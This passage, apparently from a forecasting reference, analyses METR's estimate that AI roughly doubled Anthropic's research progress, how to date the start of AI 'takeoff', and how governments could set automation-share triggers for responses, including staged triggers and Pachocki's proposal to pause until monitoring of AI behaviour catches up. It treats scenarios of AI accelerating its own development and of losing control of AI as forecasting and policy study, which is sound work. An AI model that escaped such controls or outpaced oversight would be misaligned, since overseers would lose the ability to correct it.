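The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the uplift has to be about 10, but considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

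An uplift of 10 would mean that every researcher gets ten days of work done in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and many research steps must be done in order.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. The table below leaves out the last step and takes a as two-thirds.

| Assumptions | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|
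| AI doubles progress, and labour and experiments matter equally | 6.3 |
| Labour matters more (exponent 0.7) | 3.7 |
| Labour matters less (exponent 0.3) | 21 |
| Progress is only 1.4 times as fast | 2.6 |
| Progress doubles, but AI labour causes only half of the acceleration | 3.1 |

The exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which calls both somewhat plausible. Its best guess is 0.55, which requires an uplift of 5.3. The article also cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would require an uplift of about 8.

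*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 for METR's main estimate. Putting the two ends of that interval through Cotra's steps gives labour uplifts of 2 and 16.

The weakest assumption is probably that AI labour caused nearly all of the acceleration. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments, so C may not have stayed on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting this increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The AI uplift might still be the reason the company bought more computing power, but a smaller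 labour uplift would be enough to explain the acceleration.

The doubling may have another explanation. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's progress jumped similarly in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to explain that jump. Anthropic's later jump could have come from the same improvement in training, made later, in which case the calculation attributes the doubling to the wrong cause.

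The equal split between labour and experiments is almost as doubtful. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one described a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. If labour and experiments are complements with equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, then x = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5) for a fixed C. In that case x cannot exceed 2, so no amount of labour could produce the 2.5 that the calculation requires. A strong bottleneck would therefore be evidence that something other than labour drove much of the acceleration.

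### A tenfold uplift when AI leads 26% of the work

An uplift near 10 seems to conflict with Anthropic's own index, in which AI led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026. If AI did all of that work in no time and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law would limit the uplift to 1.35. To reach an uplift of 10, people would have to do the other 74% of the work 7.4 times faster. AI's share had been rising quickly and may have been higher by October, but even a share of 40% would raise the 1.35 limit only to 1.67.

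They may have sped up a lot. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so it had a part in most of what it didn't lead. Suppose that AI leads 26% of the work and makes it 50 times faster, that it collaborates on 65%, and that it makes the last 9% go 1.5 times faster:

| Speed-up on the work where AI collaborates | Total uplift |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 |
| 3 times | 3.5 |
| 5 times | 5.1 |
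| 10 times | 7.7 |
| 20 times | 10.2 |

A twentyfold speed-up means a person who used to spend 20 hours on a task now spends one, while still directing the AI closely. That happens with some debugging. The Next Web describes an incident in which Claude took about two hours to find and confirm a fix that would normally take two to three days, or roughly 8 to 12 times as long in working hours. But Anthropic chose that example, and the average meeting, code review or research decision is unlikely to have sped up as much.

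A controlled experiment found a smaller gain, although it compared two AI models with each other. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to speed up a training script using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Fable 5 would give a tenfold uplift over working without AI only if Opus 4.6 already gave an uplift of about 5.5. Anthropic's staff also use stronger internal models, so their uplift could be higher than a test of Fable 5 would measure.

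Weighting could explain part of the gap, because the tasks that AI leads may have filled more than 26% of working time before AI. To explain a tenfold uplift on their own, they would have had to fill at least 90% of it. They would then have taken about 26 times as long, on average, as the other tasks, which seems very unlikely.

Researchers can also shift towards the kinds of work that AI leads. If the tasks were good substitutes (σ = 2), a 36-fold speed-up on 26% of the original working time would produce an uplift of 10. With Cobb-Douglas, the same uplift would require a speed-up of about 7,000-fold. This explanation therefore works only if extra work of the kind AI does well can largely replace the rest of research, and the interviews about experiments suggest that it can't.

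The uplift may also be overstated. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits the calculation well, but such reports have been wrong before. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa recounts, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, though, and the AI was much weaker.

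People may also overstate the uplift by comparing their time with AI to the time the same task would take by hand, even if they would not have done that task without AI. Suppose a researcher spends four hours on an analysis with AI that would take 40 hours by hand, an apparent uplift of 10. Without AI, the researcher might have done a simpler analysis in eight hours that was nearly as useful, so the gain in valuable work is closer to 2. In April 2026, when a survey of Anthropic's staff had suggested a fourfold gain, Redwood Research guessed that the true uplift was about 1.55.

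An uplift of 3 or 4 would be much easier to reconcile with the 26%, because AI would have to make the collaborative work only about three times faster. Cotra's steps also give about 3 if progress is 1.4 times as fast or if AI labour caused only half of a doubling. But METR based its view of AI's role partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't rule out the higher figure.

The most useful missing number is how long people now spend on work they do in collaboration with AI, compared with how long the same work would take without it. An experiment could randomly assign such tasks to people with and without AI, but METR has found that many developers no longer want to work without it. Comparing a new model with an old one avoids that problem, but doesn't show how much time the old model was already saving.

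## Where to start counting, and why nobody has agreed

An uplift of 3 or 10 describes how fast people work at one moment. Measuring how long the shift to full automation takes also requires a starting point. Forecasters often call this shift "takeoff", and its duration is the time from a chosen low automation share to full or nearly full automation. They have not agreed on where to start, and Davidson calls his own starting point, one of the best known, "fairly arbitrary".

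### Starting at 20% of cognitive tasks

Davidson counts from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. Each term has a specific meaning:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cognitive task | Any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak |
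| Readily | Adapting the AI and the workflow would be profitable, and organizations could finish within a year if they made it a priority |
| Automate | AI is good enough at the task, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it |
| Economic value in 2020 | The total pay people earned in 2020 while doing the task |

World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so automating 20% of that labour would be worth around $10 trillion a year. Davidson considers 5% too low a starting point because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for it. At 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy, so the count would miss much of the change. These reasons rule out very low and very high starting points, but they support 15% or 30% about as well as 20%. In the slow world described at the start of this reference,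 automation takes three years to rise from 15% to 30%.

Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* answers several objections to the measure, including that nobody could measure the percentage in practice. Davidson agrees that doing so would be very hard and would take many arbitrary judgement calls, but replies that a sceptic can treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale between today's AI and full automation. That is good enough for a simulation, but it doesn't help someone who has to announce that the share has reached 20%.

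Another objection is that automating one task makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate, because it standardizes the work around them. For example, a pharmacy that receives prescriptions electronically can automate dose checks more easily than one that receives them on paper. The same AI could therefore automate more tasks in an economy that has had 20% of its tasks automated for years than in one that has just reached that share. Davidson accepts this but leaves it out of the model, and expects that including it would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely.

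### Starting from world output

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed judging the speed of takeoff by world output instead of by counting tasks. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent years. Takeoff would be fast if annual growth went straight from 5% to 100%.

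If this test is applied to doublings of any length, growth was slow for nearly all of recorded history. AI Impacts, a research project, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify, because the doubling time never shrank by as much as a factor of three from one doubling to the next. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, it fell from 223 years around 1820 to 83 around 1870 and 33 around 1913.

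The test's main advantage is that economists already measure output. But it puts two events in order and doesn't give a starting date. To set one, Davidson suggests counting from the year when world output grows by 5% to the year when it grows by 20%, excluding growth that is only recovery from a war or disaster.

The main weakness of both measures is that output can lag far behind what AI can do. In an online chat about the doubling test (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expected output to stay on its usual trend until the world ends abruptly. One reason was that regulation and other delays keep new technology out of the economy. For example, people can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour would hardly get it to patients any sooner.

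A mild version of this lag has already occurred. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a more mathematical objection, which is that AI can improve steadily for years and still be too small a part of the economy to affect total output. To see how, suppose AI-driven output starts at 0.01, everything else starts at 100, AI's part grows fivefold every year, and the rest grows by 3%:

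| Year | AI-driven output | Everything else | Growth of total output that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 109 | 4% |
| 4 | 6.3 | 113 | 7% |
| 5 | 31 | 116 | 24% |
| 6 | 156 | 119 | 87% |
| 7 | 781 | 123 | 228% |

The first one-year doubling begins soon after the end of year 5, when output is only about 49% higher than four years earlier. By Christiano's test, this counts as a fast takeoff, even though the AI part of the economy grew at the same rate every year.

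Davidson's simulations don't settle which kind of takeoff to expect. The four-year doubling came first in 74% of runs under one set of assumptions about the computing power needed for full automation, and in 49% of runs that assumed less was needed.

### Starting from faster research, or from AI working alone

Someone worried about AI speeding up its own development could start counting at the first measurable speed-up of AI research. By this standard, takeoff may well have begun. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies.

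It is much harder to say when automation began. In 2023 a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave the hypothetical example of the coding tool Codex doing 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Even if Codex did that share instantly, the whole project would go only 1.01 times as fast under Amdahl's law. That speed-up would be nearly impossible to detect. Later AI tools had larger effects, but the developers in METR's early experiment couldn't tell whether AI was making them faster or slower.

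A larger speed-up is easier to detect, but someone has to choose how large it should be. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* grades AI by how much it speeds up the labour in AI R&D, so the grade mostly doesn't depend on whether a shortage of computing power is holding research back. Davidson suggests counting from when AI doubles the output of cognitive work to when AI multiplies that output by ten. Under Amdahl's law, a 10% speed-up requires AI to take over at least 9% of the original working time, and a doubling requires at least 50%. AI's share of that time takes nearly eight years to rise from 9% to 50% in the slow world and a year and a half in the fast one.

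Others start counting much later. One option is adequacy, Cotra's term for the point where AI could make some progress without any people. In her estimates on Planned Obsolescence, AI research could go from adequacy to parity in a couple of years, then to supremacy within another year. Takeoff to supremacy would last about three years if counted from adequacy, or one year if counted from parity.

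Cotra (2026) also discusses the classic definition of takeoff, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*. Bostrom measures the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any cognitive task a person can, to superintelligence, which far surpasses people. Cotra considers both terms slippery. She argues that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version in mind, which makes the period from AGI to superintelligence look longer. She would rather measure effects in the physical world, such as how many years' worth of progress at the old human pace in batteries, materials and spacecraft happens in one calendar year.

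Forecasters use nearly the same event as both a starting point and an end point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) ends at 99% automation of AI R&D. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start once AI has automated AI research and study how fast progress would be after that. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, forecasts AI R&D without any human involvement. Many people would call that the end point of automation in the field, but Clark opens with the line "AI systems are about to start building themselves."

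### No natural zero

Counting from zero is difficult because machines were automating work long before anyone built an AI. One objection in the *Takeoff speeds report* is that people have already automated over 70% of the tasks of 1700 without explosive growth. Davidson replies that the growth rate depends on how fast automation happens. If automating 90% of tasks raises output per person tenfold, it adds about 0.8% a year to growth when spread over 300 years and about 26% a year when spread over ten.

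The reply is convincing about growth, but it also means that a count starting in 1700 would consist mostly of slow changes unrelated to AI. Starting later changes the percentage. Suppose an office had 100 hours of work a week in 1980. By 2020, ordinary software had taken over 30 of those hours, and AI has since taken over another 14. The automated share is 44% if the count starts in 1980, but 20% (14 of the remaining 70 hours) if it starts in 2020. The 20% is the better figure for studying AI, although 2020 is only a convenient starting date, since some of the software in use by then was already AI.

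### Low shares and measurement error

Starting at 1% or 5% captures more of the change, but the share climbs slowly there, so a small measurement error shifts the starting date a lot. Suppose a survey can be wrong by three percentage points either way. When it shows 5%, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. The table shows how long the share takes to climb through that range:

| Measured share | Possible true share | Slow world | Fast world |
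|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% to 8% | 4.8 years | 1.0 year |
| 20% | 17% to 23% | 1.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 47% to 53% | 0.8 years | 0.2 years |

With the same survey, a measured share of 1% would be almost useless, because the true share could be zero or 4%.

Informed people have disagreed by much more than three percentage points. In 2023 Davidson estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because the AI market was worth $10 billion to $100 billion a year, while 1% of the world's labour costs about $500 billion. Astral Codex Ten, discussing the same study, couldn't rule out that AI could already do 20% of jobs. Market size is weak evidence because it reflects what customers already buy, while Davidson's definition is about what AI could do within a year of adjustment. The low figure was probably closer to the truth in 2023, but AI may have passed the starting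 point before anyone could show it.

### Different questions need different starts

Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because people measure takeoff duration for different reasons. Davidson lists several, including how much warning the world gets, how long safety researchers can study AI systems that resemble dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous themselves, and how far AI spreads before one group can dominate the others. A warning period should start when people can see clear evidence of danger, and the time for safety research should start when the systems worth studying exist. Either could happen before or after AI can automate 20% of tasks.

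The length of takeoff also depends on which field is measured. Davidson's simulations have a median takeoff of 2.9 years for the whole economy but 4.3 years for software and hardware research. Research takes longer even though Davidson assumes it is somewhat easier to automate, because it also reaches 20% earlier. By the time AI could automate 20% of the whole economy, it may already have automated most of AI R&D and be speeding up the remaining automation.

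A milestone can also come too late to be useful. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra describes AI that could sustain itself without people as a "pretty late milestone". She expects weaker versions, such as how many people a given population of AI systems would still need, to be more relevant to policymaking.

### A crossing that leaves no trace

Even people who agree on a definition may not notice when the starting point passes. Adequacy is an extreme case, since no company would hand its research over to AI just to test for it. Even a company that did might wait years for an answer, because Cotra imagines tens of thousands of AI agents writing a lot of bad code and, over years, advancing AI research a little. Davidson's start is a milder case, because AI could readily automate a task that no organization has tried to hand over.

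Looking back doesn't necessarily settle the date either. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that people can always find an earlier system that seems, in hindsight, to have announced the later one. An almost-working nuclear reactor preceded the first working one, but only by about an hour. A historian can make a takeoff look long by starting with an early forerunner, or short by starting with the first system that had a large effect.

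Starting the count at an unmistakable event, such as full automation of AI research, would leave out the acceleration before it. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, "could 'start' well before fully automating AI research". Davidson tested how much this feedback matters by running the same scenarios with and without it. In the middle scenario, going from 20% to 100% of tasks took 14 years without help from AI and 5 years with it.

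Forecasters disagree about how strong the early feedback is. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because the group now expects smaller speed-ups before that point. Someone who expects little early feedback has less reason to start counting at a low share.

### The same climb from three starts

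On the S-curve from the beginning of this reference, the time to reach an 80% share depends on the starting share as follows:

| Starting share | Slow world | Fast world |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 5% | 14.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 20% | 9.2 years | 1.8 years |

An argument about definitions is therefore an argument about two years in the fast world and about a decade in the slow one.

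The end point matters just as much, because moving the end from 80% to 99% adds as much time as moving the start from 20% to 1%.

Different starting points can also hide a real disagreement. Suppose two forecasters both predict a four-year takeoff to 80%, but one counts from 1% and the other from 20%. The second expects much slower progress, because their forecast implies that going from 1% to 80% would take 8.6 years.

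### What to publish instead of one number

A forecaster can report several takeoff durations, for example starting from 5%, 20% and 50%, and do so separately for AI R&D and the whole economy. Readers can then compare forecasts that use the same starting point and cover the same tasks. However, there is no longer a single headline figure, and people with an agenda can quote whichever duration suits them. Each duration should also use the same kind of share at both ends, either the share of tasks AI could automate or the share it has automated. Davidson points out that AI might become able to overpower humanity before it adds $10 trillion a year to the economy, because companies take time to deploy it. A duration that started at the $10 trillion mark and ended when AI gained that ability would then be negative.

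Publishing the whole curve, with the share and its margin of error at each date, lets readers choose their own start and end dates. This suits researchers best, but it is expensive because someone has to keep measuring the same task list in the same way for years. Laws and company policies would also have no single date to refer to, and the early part of the curve would be mostly noise.

Davidson also describes the world at fixed times before full automation, which doesn't require choosing a starting share. In the simulations, the median doubling time of world output is 21 years at ten years before full automation, 8.4 years at five years before, and 2.4 years at two years before. Davidson warns that this growth is too fast because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI. Outside a simulation, nobody can count back from full automation until it has happened.

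A dated baseline is probably the best choice for a law or a company commitment because, like a fixed task list, it can't be changed later. A government could publish a task list and the share of those tasks automated as of January 1, 2027, and measure later changes against that share. But the date would be arbitrary, the count would leave out earlier automation, and results would be hard to compare between countries that chose different dates.

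If counting has to start at a percentage of tasks automated, that percentage should be several times larger than the measurement error. An error of three percentage points rules out 5% and allows 20%, which is a more practical argument for Davidson's 20% than the one Davidson gives.

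## Choosing a threshold when timelines are uncertain

The share of tasks at which people should act may differ from the share they can measure reliably. Responses such as a new inspection agency, or security strong enough to stop foreign spies from stealing a model, take time to put in place, so a high threshold leaves too little time if AI's share of tasks grows fast. A low threshold allows more time, but if growth is slow, the response starts years before anyone needs it.

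### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration. A government wants a response ready before AI could automate 80% of tasks, and preparing it takes three years. The share follows the S-curve from earlier, with k = 0.3 in the slow world and k = 1.5 in the fast one. On that curve, ln(s/(1 − s)) rises by k every year, so the latest share at which the government can start and still finish in time solves

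$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - 3k$$

The right-hand side is 1.39 − 4.5 = −3.11 in the fast world, which gives a share of about 4%. In the slow world it is 1.39 − 0.9 = 0.49, which gives about 62%.

| Trigger | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | On time | 12 years early |
| 20% | 1.2 years late | 6.2 years early |
| 62% | 2.4 years late | On time |

With the 62% trigger, AI could already automate 99% of tasks in the fast world by the time the response was ready.

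The size of these mistakes doesn't depend on the 80% deadline. If L is the lead time, the low trigger is early by L(k_fast/k_slow − 1) years in the slow world, and the high trigger is late by L(1 − k_slow/k_fast) years in the fast one. Here k_fast is five times k_slow, so the low trigger is 4L years early and the high trigger is 0.8L years late. Cutting the lead time from three years to one would move the two triggers to 47% and 75% and shrink the mistakes to four years and about ten months. A government that can't agree on a percentage may therefore gain more from drafting the law and recruiting the inspectors in advance than from arguing further about the number.

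### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability of the fast world, D the cost of being late, and c the cost of each needless year. The low trigger has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 12c, and the high trigger has an expected cost of pD. The low trigger is better when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{12c}{D}$$

If being late is as bad as 100 needless years (D = 100c), the right-hand side is 0.12 and the low trigger is better when p is above about 11%. If D = 20c, p must be above about 38%. Someone who thinks a late response could mean permanently losing control of AI might set D at 1,000c, and would then choose the low trigger if p is above about 1%.

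Much of the disagreement over thresholds is probably about D and c rather than p. Two people who both give the fast world a 25% chance should choose opposite triggers if one thinks D is 100c and the other thinks it is 20c.

In this example, a compromise trigger of 20% is never better than both of the triggers it falls between. If any lateness causes a fixed loss D, the 20% trigger incurs that loss in the fast world and also wastes six years in the slow one. If the loss instead grows with each late year, the expected loss is linear in ln(s/(1 − s)) between the two triggers, so one of them is always at least as good as anything in between.

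A compromise trigger can be the best choice when the pace might also be intermediate. Suppose there is also a medium world with k = 0.6, where the right trigger is 40%, and the chances are 5% for fast, 60% for medium and 35% for slow. With D = 100c, the expected loss is 6.9c for the 4% trigger, 6.1c for the 40% trigger and 65c for the 62% trigger. The 40% trigger is slightly better than the 4% trigger because it wastes fewer years, which outweighs the small chance of disaster.

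### What the early pace reveals

The share of tasks automated takes about one year to rise from 1% to 4% in the fast world and five years in the slow one. A government that knew when the share passed each of those points could tell which world it was in just as the share reached the low trigger. It could then avoid the tradeoff by starting the response in the fast world and waiting for 62% in the slow one.

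A survey with an error of three percentage points can't distinguish 1% from 4%. The pace may also change later. Suppose k is 0.3 until the share reaches 20%, and then AI begins to speed up its own development and k jumps to 1.5. Until then, the data would look the same as in the slow world, so the government would wait for 62% when it should have acted at 15%, and it would be 2.4 years late.

Toner and colleagues warn that extreme "intelligence explosion" scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. A slow start should therefore lower p, but not to zero. How far to lower it depends on how much someone expects AI to speed up its own development later.

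### Acting in stages

A staged trigger starts the cheap parts of a response early and delays the expensive parts until the evidence improves. In the worked example, suppose planning takes the first of the three years, and that having plans ready too early costs only a tenth as much per year as having the full response ready too early. Planning starts when the share of tasks automated reaches 4%. One year later, the share is about 17% in the fast world and 6% in the slow one, a gap large enough to detect even with a survey that has a three-point error.

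In the fast world, the government immediately starts the remaining two years of work and finishes at 80%. In the slow world, it shelves the plans until the share reaches 69%. With this first stage, starting early wastes about 1.2c instead of 12c, which lowers the break-even probability from 11% to about 1% when D = 100c, and from 38% to about 6% when D = 20c. Almost anyone who takes the fast world seriously should therefore accept the first stage.

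Plans go out of date, and 12 years is a long time to leave one unused. Stages also make it easy to keep approving studies and never approve anything else. That is less likely if the plan states in advance what share of automated tasks, and what pace of automation, will start the second stage.

A stricter version makes AI development wait for the response. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for AI companies to adopt common limits. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. With a limit at 80%, a late start in the fast world would delay AI by 2.4 years but would not leave people unprotected. This works only if every leading company stops, because if one continues, the limit becomes an ordinary trigger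 that came too late.

Pachocki's limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for limits. One is that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in the share of work they can automate.

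### Triggers on the rate of change

In the slow world, the share never rises by more than 7.5 percentage points in a year, so a rule to act if it rises by 10 points within 12 months would never take effect. Using the 62% trigger as a backstop would make the response on time there. In the fast world, the rule would take effect when the share reached about 13%, ten months late, compared with 2.4 years late for the 62% trigger alone.

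A rule based on ratios can do even better in theory. If the government acts at 4% only when the share has at least tripled in the past year, and keeps the backstop, it will be on time in both worlds. But the rule depends on knowing that the share was 1% and not 2% a year earlier, so a small measurement error could change the decision. Waiting for a rise of 10 points delays action by ten months but gives a signal that people can trust.

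Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from its models, already includes a threshold based on the rate of progress. According to Cotra's summary of the version in effect since July 2026, the company must see or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating that research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

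Tying the trigger to the acceleration itself partly answers METR's objection that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. It also removes the need for a task list. However, the company has to choose a baseline period and determine what caused the change. Determining the cause is hard, as shown by the dispute over whether AI labour explains most of Anthropic's acceleration or less than half of it.

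Rates also take time to measure. Suppose progress runs at the old pace for six months and then at three times that pace for another six. The average for the year is double the old pace, but by the time anyone can calculate it, the pace has been triple for six months. The words "or expect" in the policy allow Anthropic to act sooner, if it chooses to rely on them.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a practical example of an early stage. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because a warning must come before the risk is high to leave any lead time.

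### What probabilities people hold

In 2023, Davidson published a full distribution of takeoff durations, assuming that AI can do all cognitive tasks by 2100. Both columns measure takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of tasks to when it could readily automate 100%.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Cognitive tasks in the whole economy | AI R&D tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | Not given |
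| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson described these numbers as "very much in flux", and they depended heavily on how much computing power it would take to train such AI. With a much lower requirement, the chance of an economy-wide takeoff in under three years rose from 50% to 70%. The simulation used to produce these numbers is also sensitive to its settings. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years, compared with the 2.9 years mentioned earlier.

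The fast world takes four years to go from 20% to 99%, so Davidson gave more than even odds to a takeoff at least that fast, which is above both break-even probabilities. The quarter of the distribution at the top of the table, where takeoff lasts less than a year, is a bigger problem for anyone designing a trigger. In that case, the share three years before the 80% mark is too close to zero for any survey to detect, so no threshold on that share can give three years' notice. The response has to be much quicker or start for some other reason.

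Forecasts from late 2026 mostly give dates rather than durations, and many of them changed after METR estimated that capabilities progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. All of the project's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This roughly means that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

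Cotra reached a similar conclusion from the same evidence. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That result shouldn't be read as a probability.

Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards full automation of AI R&D coming soon, but only moderately towards progress continuing to accelerate afterwards. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of computing bottlenecks. This evidence doesn't test the milder view that computing power will limit progress to several times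 today's pace, and Davidson thinks that view could still prove right or wrong.

The break-even rule uses a pace, so a forecast date must first be converted into one. A forecaster who accepts that AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, and who expects full automation by the end of 2027, expects the remaining automation to take about 16 months. Anyone who gives that even a 40% chance should choose the low trigger under either cost assumption. But the share for AI R&D passed 4% some time ago, and a three-year response started in December 2026 would not be ready until December 2029, so it is more useful to ask what a government or company can do in that field in one year.

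Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 timeline allows, but also if it relies entirely on 2027 and has no fallback in case AI takes longer. The most alarmed forecasters could easily neglect the need for a fallback. A staged response avoids both problems better than a single trigger does.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow world in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy and society. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products happen on different timescales, each with its own speed limit. They reject fast takeoff and present slow change as the median outcome, but they attach no probabilities to it, so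 their essay doesn't supply a value for p.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. On that view, a needless year of emergency measures does serious harm in itself, so c is high, which raises the break-even probability. They would rather reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which looks a lot like the less burdensome first stage of a staged response.

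Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of extinction risk expect no takeoff at all. On this view, AI that automates scientific research might speed it up modestly or only keep it from slowing down. Someone who thinks this could expect powerful AI very soon and still see no reason to set a low threshold.

The acceleration at Anthropic since the essay appeared in April 2025 is evidence against a slow pace inside AI companies, but it is weak evidence about how soon hospitals, courts or building sites will automate their work. The deployed share across the economy could follow the slow world even if AI's capabilities in AI research follow the fast one. Davidson expected something like this in 2023. He thought capabilities would take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, while deployment would take about ten to go from 20% to more than 95%, if the AI was safe to deploy. A committee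 could therefore reasonably wait for a high deployed share before retraining office workers, but secure AI models at a low AI R&D share.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of automation shares are now old enough to check. On its default settings, Davidson's 2023 model projected that AI would automate 1% of all cognitive tasks by around 2029. One user assumed that training fully capable AI would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations instead of 10³⁶. With that change, the model projected that AI would automate 4% of AI R&D tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with explosive growth in mid-2028.

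The 32% looks impressive beside Anthropic's 26%, but there are several readings for 2026 to choose from:

| Reading | Share of AI R&D | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assumption for January | 25% to 50% | The share that fits an uplift of 1.33 to 2 under Amdahl's law |
| Anthropic, February | Under 1% | Tasks that AI leads |
| Anthropic, August | 26% | Tasks that AI leads |
| Anthropic, August | More than 90% | Tasks on which AI at least collaborates |
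| Anthropic, August | 0% | Tasks that AI does autonomously |

METR's assumption comes from its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses". The assumption is at least 25 times Anthropic's figure for the following month. The two don't really contradict each other, because AI can speed up a lot of work before it leads any of it. The variant's 32% differs from both because the model simulates what AI could automate rather than who leads the work at one company. Its closeness to 26% is only mild evidence for the variant.

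The default forecast was probably too slow. By July 2026, an AI system had completed 16% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Freelance projects are a small and unusually digital part of the economy, so this result doesn't prove that AI can readily automate 1% of all cognitive work by value. But it would be surprising if that took until 2029.

Forecasts of other measures are easier to score. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, in April 2025. Ten months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. By November, their group estimated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario, so the forecast looked too slow on this measure, although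 it had looked too fast on the earlier ones.

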